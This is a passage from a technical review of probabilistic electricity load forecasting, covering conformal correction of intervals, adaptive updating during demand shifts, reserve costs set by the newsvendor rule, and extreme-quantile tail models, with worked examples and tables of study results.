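Some methods set the width of an interval from past forecast errors, but a few errors are a poor guide to the spread. By default, the statsforecast library uses errors from only two earlier test windows. *pyconformal* (2026) reports that the library's 90 percent intervals covered 64.7 percent of electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. That is close to two thirds, the chance that a new error is smaller than the larger of two earlier ones. With ten windows, coverage was about 80 percent. A 90 percent interval requires at least nine past errors, and a 99 percent interval requires at least 99.

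Changes in demand can reduce coverage more. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 GW, so a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 GW on either side of the forecast. If load rises by 1 GW and the forecast does not change, coverage falls to 74 percent. If the forecast stays right on average but the standard deviation doubles, coverage falls to 59 percent.

### Conformalised quantile regression

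Romano and colleagues correct the limits using data that the model has not seen:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the lower quantile l and the upper quantile u on the training set only.
3. For each load y in the calibration set, compute the score max(l − y, y − u). The score is positive if the load is outside its interval and negative if it is inside, and its size is the distance to the nearest limit.
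4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it Q.
5. For a new hour, issue the interval from l − Q to u + Q.

If a model's 80 percent interval for one calibration evening runs from 40 to 46 GW, a load of 47 GW would score 1.0 and a load of 44.5 GW would score −1.5. Suppose the scores for nine such evenings are −2.5, −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so only five of the nine loads were inside their intervals. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, Q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.8 GW. If the model's interval for tomorrow is 39.5 to 45.5 GW, the forecaster issues 38.7 to 46.3 GW. If the model's intervals were too wide, Q would be negative and the correction would narrow them.

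The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration data and the new observation are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the ten scores, so it is no higher than Q with a probability of 8/10. If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds however bad the quantile model is, although a bad model usually produces wide intervals.

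The stated coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. With nine evenings, the coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 1,000 independent calibration hours and a 90 percent interval, the standard deviation is about one point.

Because both limits move by the same distance, most misses can still be on one side. Romano and colleagues describe a version with a separate correction for each limit, which would suit an operator worried mainly about high load. In their tests, the separate corrections made the neural networks' intervals 13 percent wider.

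### A test on the Croatian transmission system

Matulin, Capuder and Plavšić, in *Short-Term Probabilistic Load Forecasting Based on Conformalized Quantile Regression*, applied the method to hourly Croatian load from 2018 to 2022, using four years for training and calibration and one for testing. Their model was a quantile forest with 500 trees. It used earlier loads and the calendar as inputs, plus the previous day's temperatures in four cities for the day-ahead forecasts. The table compares this model with a forest that adds a band of constant width, also set from calibration errors. Widths appear to be fractions of average load.

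| Horizon | Method | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Quantile forest, uncorrected | 97.0% | 0.098 |
| 1 hour | Quantile forest, corrected | 90.1% | 0.084 |
| 1 hour | Forest with constant band | 90.5% | 0.087 |
| 24 hours | Quantile forest, uncorrected | 94.0% | 0.138 |
| 24 hours | Quantile forest, corrected | 89.8% | 0.129 |
| 24 hours | Forest with constant band | 89.9% | 0.132 |

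The uncorrected forest's intervals contained the actual load more often than intended, so the correction narrowed them, by 14 percent for forecasts one hour ahead and 6 percent for forecasts 24 hours ahead. The corrected intervals were only 2 to 3 percent narrower on average than the constant band. Their main advantage is that their width varies. One hour ahead, they were narrower than the band in the early morning and wider in the evening, when load is more variable. Matulin and colleagues do not report coverage by hour, which would show whether these widths were right.

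The test was also fairly easy. The data were distributed similarly in every year except 2020, when lockdowns reduced load, so the model was not tested on a lasting change. Matulin and colleagues also assigned hours to the training and calibration sets at random, which, like picking test hours at random, tends to make the errors too small. Rescaling the data does not remove the dependence between one hour and the next, although they write that it ensured exchangeability.

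### Why load is not exchangeable

Hourly load depends on recent hours and on the season, so the order of observations matters. For this reason, Jensen (2021), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting with Deep Conformalized Quantile Regression*, considers standard conformal prediction unsuitable for time series. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) notes that electricity demand combines seasonal shifts, abrupt weather-driven changes, varying volatility and recurring regimes, but that most remedies address only one kind of change.

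When demand is stable, the loss of coverage can be small. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) compares results on load data in time order and after shuffling. With a target of 90 percent, corrected intervals from a quantile network covered 89.2 percent of observations in time order and 90.2 percent after shuffling. Uncorrected intervals covered 80.1 and 85.4 percent, respectively. The correction was therefore well worth making, even though its main assumption was false.

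### Learning from recent errors

The simplest online method recalculates the correction at every forecast. In the Victorian example, *pyconformal* reached the stated coverage by using all the errors known at each forecast time. The recalculations took at most a tenth of a second for the whole series because the model did not need refitting.

If demand keeps changing, old errors become misleading, so the forecaster can drop them or give them less weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) reports that, with weighted errors, the possible loss of coverage depends on the weights and on how fast the distribution drifts. A short window of recent errors adapts quickly but leaves few errors for estimating an extreme quantile.

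A rolling window can also adjust one limit of the interval sooner than the other. Suppose demand falls sharply and the forecaster corrects the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles separately, using 14 days of errors. The lower limit starts to drop once the new errors make up more than 5 percent of the window, which takes less than a day. The upper limit doesn't come down fully until the new errors make up 95 percent of the window, which takes nearly two weeks, and the interval is much too wide until then.

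Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed, changes the nominal level instead. If the target miss rate is α, the forecaster uses a working value αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.10 and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. With a larger γ, the intervals adapt faster but their widths vary more.

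Whatever happens to demand, the miss rate approaches α in the long run. The reason is that αₜ cannot drift far. Once it falls below zero, the method issues an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, and once it rises above one, the interval is empty and always misses. Adding up the updates over T forecasts then limits the gap between the actual miss rate and α to

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

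With the values above and α₁ = α, this bound is 2 percentage points for a year of hourly forecasts but 25 points for 30 days, so the guarantee has little practical value during the first month of a crisis.

It also allows intervals too wide to be useful. After 23 misses in a row, αₜ would fall from 0.10 to below zero. In a test on half-hourly demand in New South Wales, *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) reports an infinite average width for one adaptive method, although its median width was close to those of the other methods.

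Restoring coverage often requires wider intervals. For daily electricity demand in Victoria, *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) found that coverage fell too low after September 2014 unless the method widened its intervals. However, in forecasts three days ahead, one method's intervals were 19 percent narrower than another's and had slightly better coverage.

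A correction can also vary by hour. In *EnergyMamba*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide each score by the width of its interval, so the correction is larger where the model expects more uncertainty. This suits their Florida smart-meter data, in which the standard deviation of errors rose almost in proportion to average load. They combine the scaled scores with online feedback and report about 6 percent better uncertainty estimates than the best of 15 competing methods. Because the forecasting network was also new, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the correction.

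### Updating the model's coefficients

If demand falls by 4 GW at all hours, a correction that moves both limits outwards has to widen the interval from 3.3 to 10.6 GW to restore 90 percent coverage, given the normal errors assumed above. A model that lowers its forecast by 4 GW can restore coverage and keep the original width.

de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, update the central forecast and the quantiles separately. The central forecast comes from an additive model. Its curves keep their shape, but a Kalman filter adjusts a multiplier on each one after comparing the forecast with the actual load. If offices close, for example, the effect of weekdays can shrink without a complete refit.

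Quantile regressions on the remaining errors set the limits. After each outcome, the method moves the regression coefficients a small step in the direction that lowers the pinball loss.

The study covers half-hourly net load in 14 British regions and daily load in seven US cities. The original British models were fitted to data up to 2018. The scores are CRPS values relative to the error of a forecast that always equals average load.

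| What the method updates | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US cities 2020 | US cities 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
| Central forecast only | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Quantiles only | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Both | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Updating either part was enough to prevent most of the deterioration in Britain. In the US cities, the quantiles had to be adaptive too. The best step size there was 0.01 in 2020 but 0.001 in 2021, and a step of 0.1 gave a score of 1.75 in 2021, more than three times as bad as no updating. The results in the table come from combining forecasts made with several step sizes, which avoids having to choose one.

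A model frozen in 2018 is a weak benchmark for 2020. Refitting every day cut the error of the central forecast for Britain that year by 24 percent, and the Kalman filter cut it by 32 percent, so most of the filter's gain came from using new data. The filter's daily updates also take much less computation than a refit.

### Lockdowns and the energy crisis

Studies of the French lockdown and the later energy crisis mostly measure point errors, but an interval centred on a biased forecast will also miss actual demand more often. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained models on data up to August 2019. The table gives the average percentage errors of these models' forecasts, which used measured temperatures.

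| Model | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April 2020 | 16 April–7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with a break on 16 March | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Obst and colleagues supplied the date of the break, which the third model did not detect itself, and the filter then allowed its coefficients to change much faster. Adding a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday improved the combination. That model was poor on its own, but it forecast too little load while the others forecast too much. Even the best method had twice its normal error in the first month.

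Lockdowns may affect individual homes differently. *Interval Load Forecasting for Individual Households* (2023) found that interval forecasts for four households were better overall when the data included the lockdown, a result that surprised its authors.

The drop in demand during the energy crisis lasted longer. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that French demand from October 2022 to the end of February 2023 was 10.6 percent below what the weather and calendar would have implied in 2014–2017. In the paper's forecasting test for the crisis period, an additive model with fixed coefficients had an average error of 3.5 percent. Updating the coefficients with a Kalman filter reduced the error to 1.9 percent. Adding mobile-phone data on how many people were at work lowered the error to 3.3 percent for the fixed model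 and 1.7 percent for the updated one, so updating helped more than the new data.

### An AI computing cluster

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) gives a clear example of intervals failing after demand changes. The study uses 2021 data from a cluster of 448 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The cluster drew an average of 31.2 kW, including an assumed 40 W for each idle GPU but excluding cooling. Jobs longer than a day used 70 percent of GPU-hours, so load moved in steps as jobs started and finished, and had little daily pattern.

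In mid-May, the number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350. The training period ran from March to June, so about 61 percent of the training data predated the rise. The test covered August and September, when usage was at the higher level throughout.

Yao and colleagues compared boosted trees with a convolutional network, which processes the previous 24 hours of data as a sequence. Both forecast nine quantiles. The correction works on each quantile and horizon separately:

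1. Collect the differences between actual load and the forecast quantile over the past 14 days, using only loads already known.
2. Keep those from the same workload regime as the present one (low, calm, active or volatile). If fewer than 200 remain, use the whole window.
3. Add the τ-quantile of these differences to the forecast τ-quantile, then sort the results to remove crossings.

For example, if 15 percent of recent loads exceeded the 0.95 quantile, the correction raises the quantile until only 5 percent of them would have exceeded it.

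| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Lowest coverage in any regime | CRPS (kW) | Winkler score (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest load plus past errors | 85.7% | 50.7% | 1.607 | 21.95 |
| Boosted trees | 63.4% | 57.3% | 1.746 | 25.91 |
| Boosted trees, corrected | 87.3% | 82.2% | 1.551 | 20.69 |
| Network | 87.6% | 84.3% | 1.462 | 18.59 |
| Network, corrected | 87.8% | 83.1% | 1.535 | 20.17 |

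The trees' intervals averaged 5.4 kW in width, about half the network's 10.9 kW. Yao and colleagues think the trees had learned the spread of their errors when electricity use was lower. The correction restored most of the coverage and improved the forecast from worse than simple persistence to better. At shorter horizons there was less coverage to restore, and it rose from 82.4 to 87.9 percent one hour ahead and from 73.9 to 87.9 percent four hours ahead.

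The network already tracked the change in demand, and the correction made its forecasts slightly worse. Its intervals widened to 12.6 kW for almost no extra coverage, and its CRPS rose by 5 percent. An operator should therefore compare scores with and without the correction. Leaving it on as a precaution is defensible, since it worsened the network's forecasts much less than it improved the trees' forecasts.

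### Load paths and the cost of reserves

Hourly quantiles do not describe how load moves from one hour to the next, which matters when an operator holds the same reserve for a whole day. Yao and colleagues therefore simulated 200 load paths for each forecast, using the network's uncorrected quantiles. They based the reserve on the largest amount by which each path exceeded the median forecast.

The simplest approach draws each hour independently. This inflates the reserve because 24 independent draws give 24 chances of an extreme value. For standard normal errors, the 90th percentile of the daily maximum is 2.6 if the hours are independent and 1.3 if they are perfectly correlated. Successive errors in the day-ahead forecasts had a correlation of 0.90, so independence was a poor assumption.

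The Schaake shuffle keeps each hour's draws, and therefore each hour's distribution, but rearranges the draws into more realistic paths. If one past day's error was the third highest among the sampled days at 14:00 and the second highest at 15:00, one simulated path gets the third-highest draw at 14:00 and the second-highest at 15:00. The simulated errors then persist from hour to hour as they did in the past.

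The table shows the results when a kilowatt of reserve costs a tenth as much as a kilowatt of shortage, which makes a 10 percent shortfall rate the target.

| Horizon | Cost, independent hours | Cost, shuffled paths | Saving | Shortfalls, independent | Shortfalls, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.353 | 0.326 | 7.4% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| 4 hours | 0.668 | 0.607 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 9.3% |
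| 24 hours | 1.002 | 0.896 | 10.6% | 3.3% | 7.6% |

In the day-ahead case, accepting more shortfalls reduced the average reserve from 9.43 to 7.59 kW. This is the right choice at these costs because the independent paths had led to a much larger reserve than intended.

Realistic movement between hours was not enough by itself to lower costs. Another method added complete paths of past errors to the median forecast. It reproduced the observed jumps in load well, but its costs were higher than those of independent sampling at all three horizons because it ignored whether the network predicted a calm or a volatile day.

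The cluster is tiny compared with a modern data centre and the test lasted two months, so the percentages may not carry over to a large site or a regional grid. However, independent sampling will inflate this kind of reserve wherever forecast errors persist.

### Rare conditions and sudden breaks

Correction restores coverage only on average, so intervals can still miss too often in the hours that matter most, as a fixed error band does on hot days. Separate corrections for each regime help only if the regimes match the conditions that cause errors and the past data contain enough examples of each. In the AI cluster, coverage in one regime was still as low as 82.2 percent after correction. Coverage can also exceed the target by more in some seasons than in others. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* cites a study of Singapore's electricity prices in which the coverage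 of corrected 90 percent intervals ranged from 90.5 to 99.1 percent across seasons.

A correction based on past errors cannot anticipate an abrupt change. If an operator issues each day's intervals at noon the day before and demand drops on a Tuesday morning, Wednesday's intervals are issued before Tuesday evening's errors are known, so Thursday's evening forecast is the first that can use them.

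Data from another country can fill part of this gap. Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian load model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled for size, to the French model. On the first two days of the lockdown period they studied, the transferred model's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the fixed model. By the second month, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and the transferred model had become worse than the fixed one.

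Knowing the exact dates of a disruption may not be enough to model its effect on load. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) gave a model the dates of the French and German lockdowns in retrospect and still found the drop and rebound in load hard to capture.

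## Choosing the confidence level

Even if an operator's 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of loads, the operator still has to decide whether 90 percent is the right level. At a higher level, load exceeds the upper limit in fewer hours, but the operator has to keep more capacity ready in every hour.

### What a higher level costs

Suppose forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

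| Confidence level | Half-width | Extra half-width per added percentage point | Hours a year above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,282 MW | – | 876 |
| 90% | 1,645 MW | 36 MW | 438 |
| 95% | 1,960 MW | 63 MW | 219 |
| 99% | 2,576 MW | 154 MW | 44 |

Raising the confidence level from 80 to 90 percent requires another 363 MW on the upper side and avoids 438 hours of excess load a year. Raising it from 95 to 99 percent requires another 616 MW and avoids only 175 hours. If the errors have fat tails, as load errors often do, the step from 95 to 99 percent requires even more than 616 MW.

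### The cost rule

Whether the extra capacity is worth having depends on what errors cost. Let c_u be the cost of being one megawatt short and c_o the cost of having one megawatt to spare. If the operator prepares for a load of q and the actual load is Y, the expected cost is

C(q) = c_u E(max(Y − q, 0)) + c_o E(max(q − Y, 0))

Dividing this by c_u + c_o gives the expected pinball loss for a quantile level of

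τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o)

The best q is therefore the quantile at this level, and quantile regression at that level minimises the operator's cost directly. Economists call this result the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

If a missing megawatt costs $90 for the hour and a spare one costs $10, the cost ratio is 9 to 1 and the best confidence level is 0.9. The table shows the expected cost at this and other levels, assuming the same normally distributed errors.

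| Quantile level | Capacity above the median forecast | Average shortage | Average surplus | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 MW | 399 MW | 399 MW | $39,900 |
| 0.8 | 842 MW | 112 MW | 953 MW | $19,600 |
| 0.9 | 1,282 MW | 47 MW | 1,329 MW | $17,500 |
| 0.95 | 1,645 MW | 21 MW | 1,666 MW | $18,500 |
| 0.975 | 1,960 MW | 9 MW | 1,969 MW | $20,500 |
| 0.995 | 2,576 MW | 2 MW | 2,577 MW | $25,900 |

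Preparing only for the median costs more than twice as much as preparing for the best level, 0.9. Near the best level, the cost changes slowly, and choosing 0.95 instead raises it by only 6 percent. A rough estimate of the cost ratio is therefore good enough. If a shortage cost twice as much as estimated, the best level would rise only to 0.947.

The rule holds for any distribution. *Application-Driven Learning* (2021) gives an example in which demand is either 0 or 2 MWh, with equal probability. Generation costs $10 per MWh, and the penalty for unmet demand is $100 per MWh. A shortfall therefore has a net cost of $90 per MWh and a surplus costs $10, so the ratio is again 9 to 1. Scheduling the average demand of 1 MWh has an expected cost of $60, while scheduling the 0.9 quantile, 2 MWh, costs $20. According to the paper, some operators already allow for unequal costs by adding an ad hoc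 bias to their demand forecasts.

Reserve costs need the same adjustment. If each kilowatt of reserve costs c_R, whether or not it is used, and each kilowatt of shortage costs c_S, then c_u is c_S − c_R, c_o is c_R, and the best level is 1 − c_R/c_S. Yao and colleagues used this formula for their AI cluster. When reserve cost a fifth as much as a shortage, the best level was 0.8, and planning with realistic load paths saved 15 to 18 percent compared with treating hours as independent. The saving was smaller when reserve cost a tenth as much as a shortage.

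### Where the costs come from

Market prices can be used to estimate c_u and c_o, but they may leave out the cost of a blackout. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, estimated the ratio c_u/c_o for California from the difference between real-time and day-ahead prices. A supplier who buys too little a day ahead loses money when the real-time price is higher, and one who buys too much loses money when it is lower. In 2025 the average loss from buying too little was 0.71 to 0.78 times the average loss from buying too much, depending on the area. This implies a confidence level of 0.41 to 0.44, so a supplier considering only these prices should have bought slightly less than the median forecast.

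Hong and Lee do not recommend this for an operator responsible for reliability. They instead multiply the price ratio by a reliability premium and never let the level fall below 0.5. Raising the ratio from 0.78 to 9 would require a premium of about 11.5. The premium, which is a policy choice, would then affect the level far more than the market data do.

Hong and Lee also warn against reducing shortages by inflating the forecast. When they trained neural networks on the 0.025, 0.5 and 0.975 quantiles, large under-forecasts became rarer, but in a severe case the average over-forecast rose from 109 to 1,862 MW. This is a fault in the model, because a correct median forecast does not depend on how much the operator fears shortages. They countered it with a training penalty for median forecasts that are too high on average. The operator can then schedule generation for the median and use a higher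 quantile to set the reserve.

A group's cost is also not simply the sum of its members' costs. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) sets each consumer's day-ahead bid at the newsvendor quantile, whose level depends only on prices, and adds these bids to form the group's bid. This sum is generally not the best bid for the group, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose 100 consumers have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW each. At the 0.9 level, their separate margins above forecast total 1,282 kW, but the group needs only 128 kW. The paper uses separate bids despite the extra cost because they make the bill easier to divide.

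### One bound or an asymmetric interval

An equal-tailed interval suits someone for whom errors in both directions are equally serious. An operator worried only about shortages needs one upper bound. With a 9-to-1 cost ratio, that bound is the 0.9 quantile, which is the upper limit of an 80 percent interval. An operator who hears "90 percent" and uses the upper limit of a 90 percent interval gets the 0.95 quantile instead and, in the example, pays about $1,000 an hour too much.

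Some operators also need to be able to reduce generation when load is unexpectedly low. How much downward capacity to hold is a separate decision with its own costs. If each missing megawatt costs $30 and each spare one $10, the operator should have enough downward capacity with a probability of 30/40, so the lower limit is the 0.25 quantile. The interval between the two limits runs from 674 MW below the median to 1,282 MW above it. Its coverage of 65 percent is right for these costs, even though it looks low.

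### Unequal costs in a New England forecast

Sangrody and Zhou (2017), in *An Initial Study on Load Forecasting Considering Economic Factors*, forecast New England's monthly electricity consumption one year ahead and assigned different costs to under-forecasts and over-forecasts. This again leads to quantile regression at the level given by the cost rule. They assumed τ = 0.70, which makes an under-forecast 2.3 times as expensive as an over-forecast of the same size, but did not estimate the two costs.

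The inputs were consumption in the same month of each of the previous 11 years and the month's heating and cooling degree days, which measure how cold or hot the weather was. The table gives the results for the last 40 percent of the months from January 2011 to September 2015.

| Method | Average percentage error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.72 | 2,707 |
| Neural network | 1.78 | 2,617 |
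| Support vector regression | 2.12 | 1,797 |
| Quantile regression at 0.70 | 1.99 | 1,487 |

Quantile regression had the lowest cost, although two other models had smaller percentage errors. The model with the smallest percentage error had the highest cost.

The size of the saving is much less certain. The other models were not trained on the cost used to compare them. A fairer test would have added a margin to each of their forecasts, equal to the 0.7 quantile of that model's past errors. The published figures also imply that over-forecasts made up more than 90 percent of the quantile model's total error in the test months, compared with about 79 percent for a correct 0.7 quantile with normal errors. The ordinary regression's forecasts must have been mostly too low. With 13 inputs and about 34 training months, both fits were probably unstable, so another test period could give quite different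 savings. Sangrody and Zhou also used actual degree days, which nobody knows a year ahead.

### Scheduling power stations for the median or the 99th percentile

Lebotsa, Sigauke and colleagues calculated the cost of scheduling South African power stations for a high quantile of demand instead of the median (*Short term electricity demand forecasting using partially linear additive quantile regression*, 2018). They trained their models on data from 2009 to 2011 and forecast demand at 18:00, 19:00 and 20:00. An optimiser then found the cheapest way to meet each forecast with 22 stations. The results are for 4 January 2012.

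| Hour | Median forecast | 0.99 quantile | Difference | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 29,069 MW | 29,562 MW | 493 MW | 1.7% |
| 19:00 | 28,724 MW | 29,232 MW | 508 MW | 1.8% |
| 20:00 | 29,775 MW | 29,807 MW | 32 MW | 0.1% |

Only one coal-fired station changed its output. The cheaper stations were already at full power, so this station supplied the whole difference at a fuel cost of 247.2 rands per megawatt-hour. Two other coal stations with the same fuel cost were idle and could have supplied it instead.

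The 0.99 quantiles in this table are almost certainly too low, which makes high confidence look less expensive than it is. At 20:00 the median forecast had a typical error of 327 MW. If errors of that size were normally distributed, the 0.99 quantile would be about 760 MW above the median, and load would exceed a limit only 32 MW above the median 46 percent of the time. A margin of 760 MW would add about 2.6 percent to the fuel cost.

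The calculation also leaves out much of what makes extra capacity expensive. Lebotsa and colleagues assumed that every station was already running and that starting one cost nothing, so planning for a higher quantile could never require starting another one. They also required a reserve margin of 15 percent, about 4,400 MW, which is the bottom of the usual planning range of 15 to 25 percent. The margin also has to cover breakdowns, but it is so much larger than the gap between the two forecasts that the choice of quantile hardly affected how much capacity was available.

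### The interval as a range of loads to withstand

In robust optimisation, the confidence level determines which loads a schedule must be able to handle. *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, the 2026 microgrid study, uses the range from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile in each quarter-hour. The optimiser first schedules the battery and the trade with the main grid. It then assumes the most expensive load path within these intervals and chooses the best corrections, such as switching off some of the customers' equipment. It keeps the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost.

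The table compares four forecasting models on a day with volatile load, for the smaller of two simulated grids. In decision-focused training, the forecasting model also learns from the cost of the schedules its forecasts lead to.

| Forecasting model | Actual coverage of 90% interval | Operating cost | Average cost in the worst tenth of cases | Time per optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 88% | $4,517 | $4,832 | 27 s |
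| Transformer | 91% | $4,393 | $4,706 | 30 s |
| Decision-focused training | 94% | $4,297 | $4,609 | 32 s |
| Decision-focused, extra weight on large errors | 99% | $4,175 | $4,449 | 38 s |

The results do not show that a higher confidence level saves money. Costs fell as coverage rose, but the level was 90 percent throughout, and the models with higher coverage also had better central forecasts. The typical error fell from 446 kW for the recurrent network to 379 kW for the last model. Isolating the effect of the level would require running the same model at different levels, for example 80, 95 and 99 percent.

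The longer solution times are a drawback of wider intervals, according to the paper. Re-optimising only when the schedule no longer fitted the updated forecast cut the day's total solution time from 60 to 5 minutes and raised the operating cost by 0.3 percent.

As with other sets of separate intervals, the 90 percent applies to each quarter-hour, not to the whole day. The optimiser covers the very unlikely case in which load is at its upper limit in all 96 quarter-hours, but not the case in which load is far above the limit in just one.

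### How precisely data can determine a quantile

Costs may call for a level that the data cannot support. In large samples of independent observations, the standard error of an estimated quantile is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f

where n is the number of observations and f is the probability density at the quantile. The numerator gets smaller towards the extremes, but the density shrinks faster because observations become sparse. The table gives the results for 500 observations from the same normal errors, and the number of exceedances to expect in a test on another 500.

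| Quantile level | Standard error | Expected exceedances in 500 held-out observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76 MW | 50 |
| 0.975 | 119 MW | 12.5 |
| 0.995 | 218 MW | 2.5 |

If an estimate of the 0.9 quantile is one standard error too low, demand exceeds it with a probability of 11.4 percent instead of 10. For the 0.995 quantile, the probability is 0.92 percent instead of 0.5, so the operator faces nearly twice the intended risk.

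A held-out test would probably not reveal the problem. If the 0.995 quantile is correct, there is an 8 percent chance of no exceedances and a 4 percent chance of six or more. If the forecaster rejects the model at six or more, and the true exceedance rate is 1 percent, double what it should be, the test detects the fault only 38 percent of the time. At the 0.9 level, a doubled rate would be easy to detect because it would produce about 100 exceedances instead of 50.

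With 500 consecutive hours, whose errors are correlated, both the estimate and the test would be less reliable still.

### Models for the extreme tail

*Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) states that ordinary quantile regression works well at extreme levels only if n(1 − τ), the expected number of observations above the quantile, keeps growing as the sample grows. When few observations lie above the quantile, forecasters can use extreme value theory, which describes the typical shape of a distribution's tails far from the centre.

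The most common approach is called peaks over threshold. The forecaster picks a high threshold u, such as the 0.95 quantile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which observations exceed it. The probability that an observation above u exceeds it by more than x is

(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. If p is the share of observations above the threshold, the quantile at a higher level τ is

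Q(τ) = u + (s/ξ)[(p/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1]

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. When ξ is negative, load cannot exceed u − s/ξ. The table extends the forecast whose 0.95 quantile is 46 GW, assuming s is 1 GW.

| Quantile level | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 47.4 GW | 47.6 GW | 47.9 GW |
| 0.999 | 48.7 GW | 49.9 GW | 51.9 GW |
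| 0.9999 | 49.6 GW | 52.2 GW | 58.3 GW |

The shape ξ hardly matters at 0.99, but at 0.9999 it changes the answer by almost 9 GW. It is also hard to estimate. With k observations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A sample of 500 has 25 observations above its 0.95 quantile, so the standard error is about 0.2, and the data would provide little basis for choosing between neighbouring columns of the table. A lower threshold would give more observations, but the Pareto shape may not fit so far from the extreme.

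The right shape may also depend on the kind of customer. Shi, Cator and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Distributions of Peak Loads for Non-residential Customer Segments*, found heavy tails in the peak loads of large non-residential customers. National load may not have a heavy tail, since the peaks of different customers partly cancel.

### South African peaks up to the 0.9999 quantile

*Prediction of Extreme Conditional Quantiles of Electricity Demand* (Maswanganyi, Sigauke and Ranganai, 2021) compares a tail model with two kinds of quantile regression on South Africa's daily peak demand over 6,299 days from January 1997 to May 2014. The tail model uses a Pareto distribution above a threshold and, below it, a smoothed version of the observed distribution that gives more weight to days close in time. One regression is additive and the other is nonlinear, and both use only a smooth long-term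 trend as input. The table gives each model's pinball loss, which the paper defines with an extra factor of 2.

| Quantile level | Additive regression | Nonlinear regression | Tail model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 166.0 | 161.9 | 209.3 |
| 0.99 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 56.9 |
| 0.999 | 5.53 | 5.36 | 7.93 |
| 0.9999 | 0.612 | 0.605 | 1.027 |

Maswanganyi and colleagues prefer additive regression for the three highest levels because it had the best CRPS there. But the CRPS scores a whole distribution. To calculate it, they fitted a distribution to the quantile forecasts, and a distribution of 0.99 quantiles is not a forecast of demand. The pinball loss is the appropriate score for a single quantile, and nonlinear regression has the lowest pinball loss at every level, 1 to 3 percent below that of additive regression.

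The tail model comes last at every level, but this is weak evidence of how well it extrapolates. The published counts of days outside the models' 98 percent intervals match the full 6,299 days, so the test apparently used the same data as the fit. The regressions have an advantage on those data because they minimise the pinball loss and the tail model does not. At the 0.9999 level, a correct model would have 0.6 exceedances on average in 6,299 days, and a 53 percent chance of none. A regression can achieve a low loss at that level by staying close to the highest recorded peaks.

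The evidence against the tail model is better at the 0.99 level, where a correct model would have about 63 exceedances. The tail model had 20, compared with 46 for additive regression and 57 for nonlinear regression, so its quantiles were too high. One possible reason is that its Pareto distribution is always heavy-tailed, whereas the generalised version would also have allowed a tail with an upper limit.

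### Convention, cost or reliability standard

Many organisations choose a level by convention. Australia's market operator tests whether supply can meet demand with a 10 percent probability of exceedance. Planners usually apply this percentage to the highest demand of a season or year, so they expect demand to exceed the forecast in one year out of ten. But an hourly 0.9 quantile is exceeded in 876 hours a year. If 100 independent days could each set the annual peak, a 10 percent risk for the year would correspond to a daily level of 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.999.

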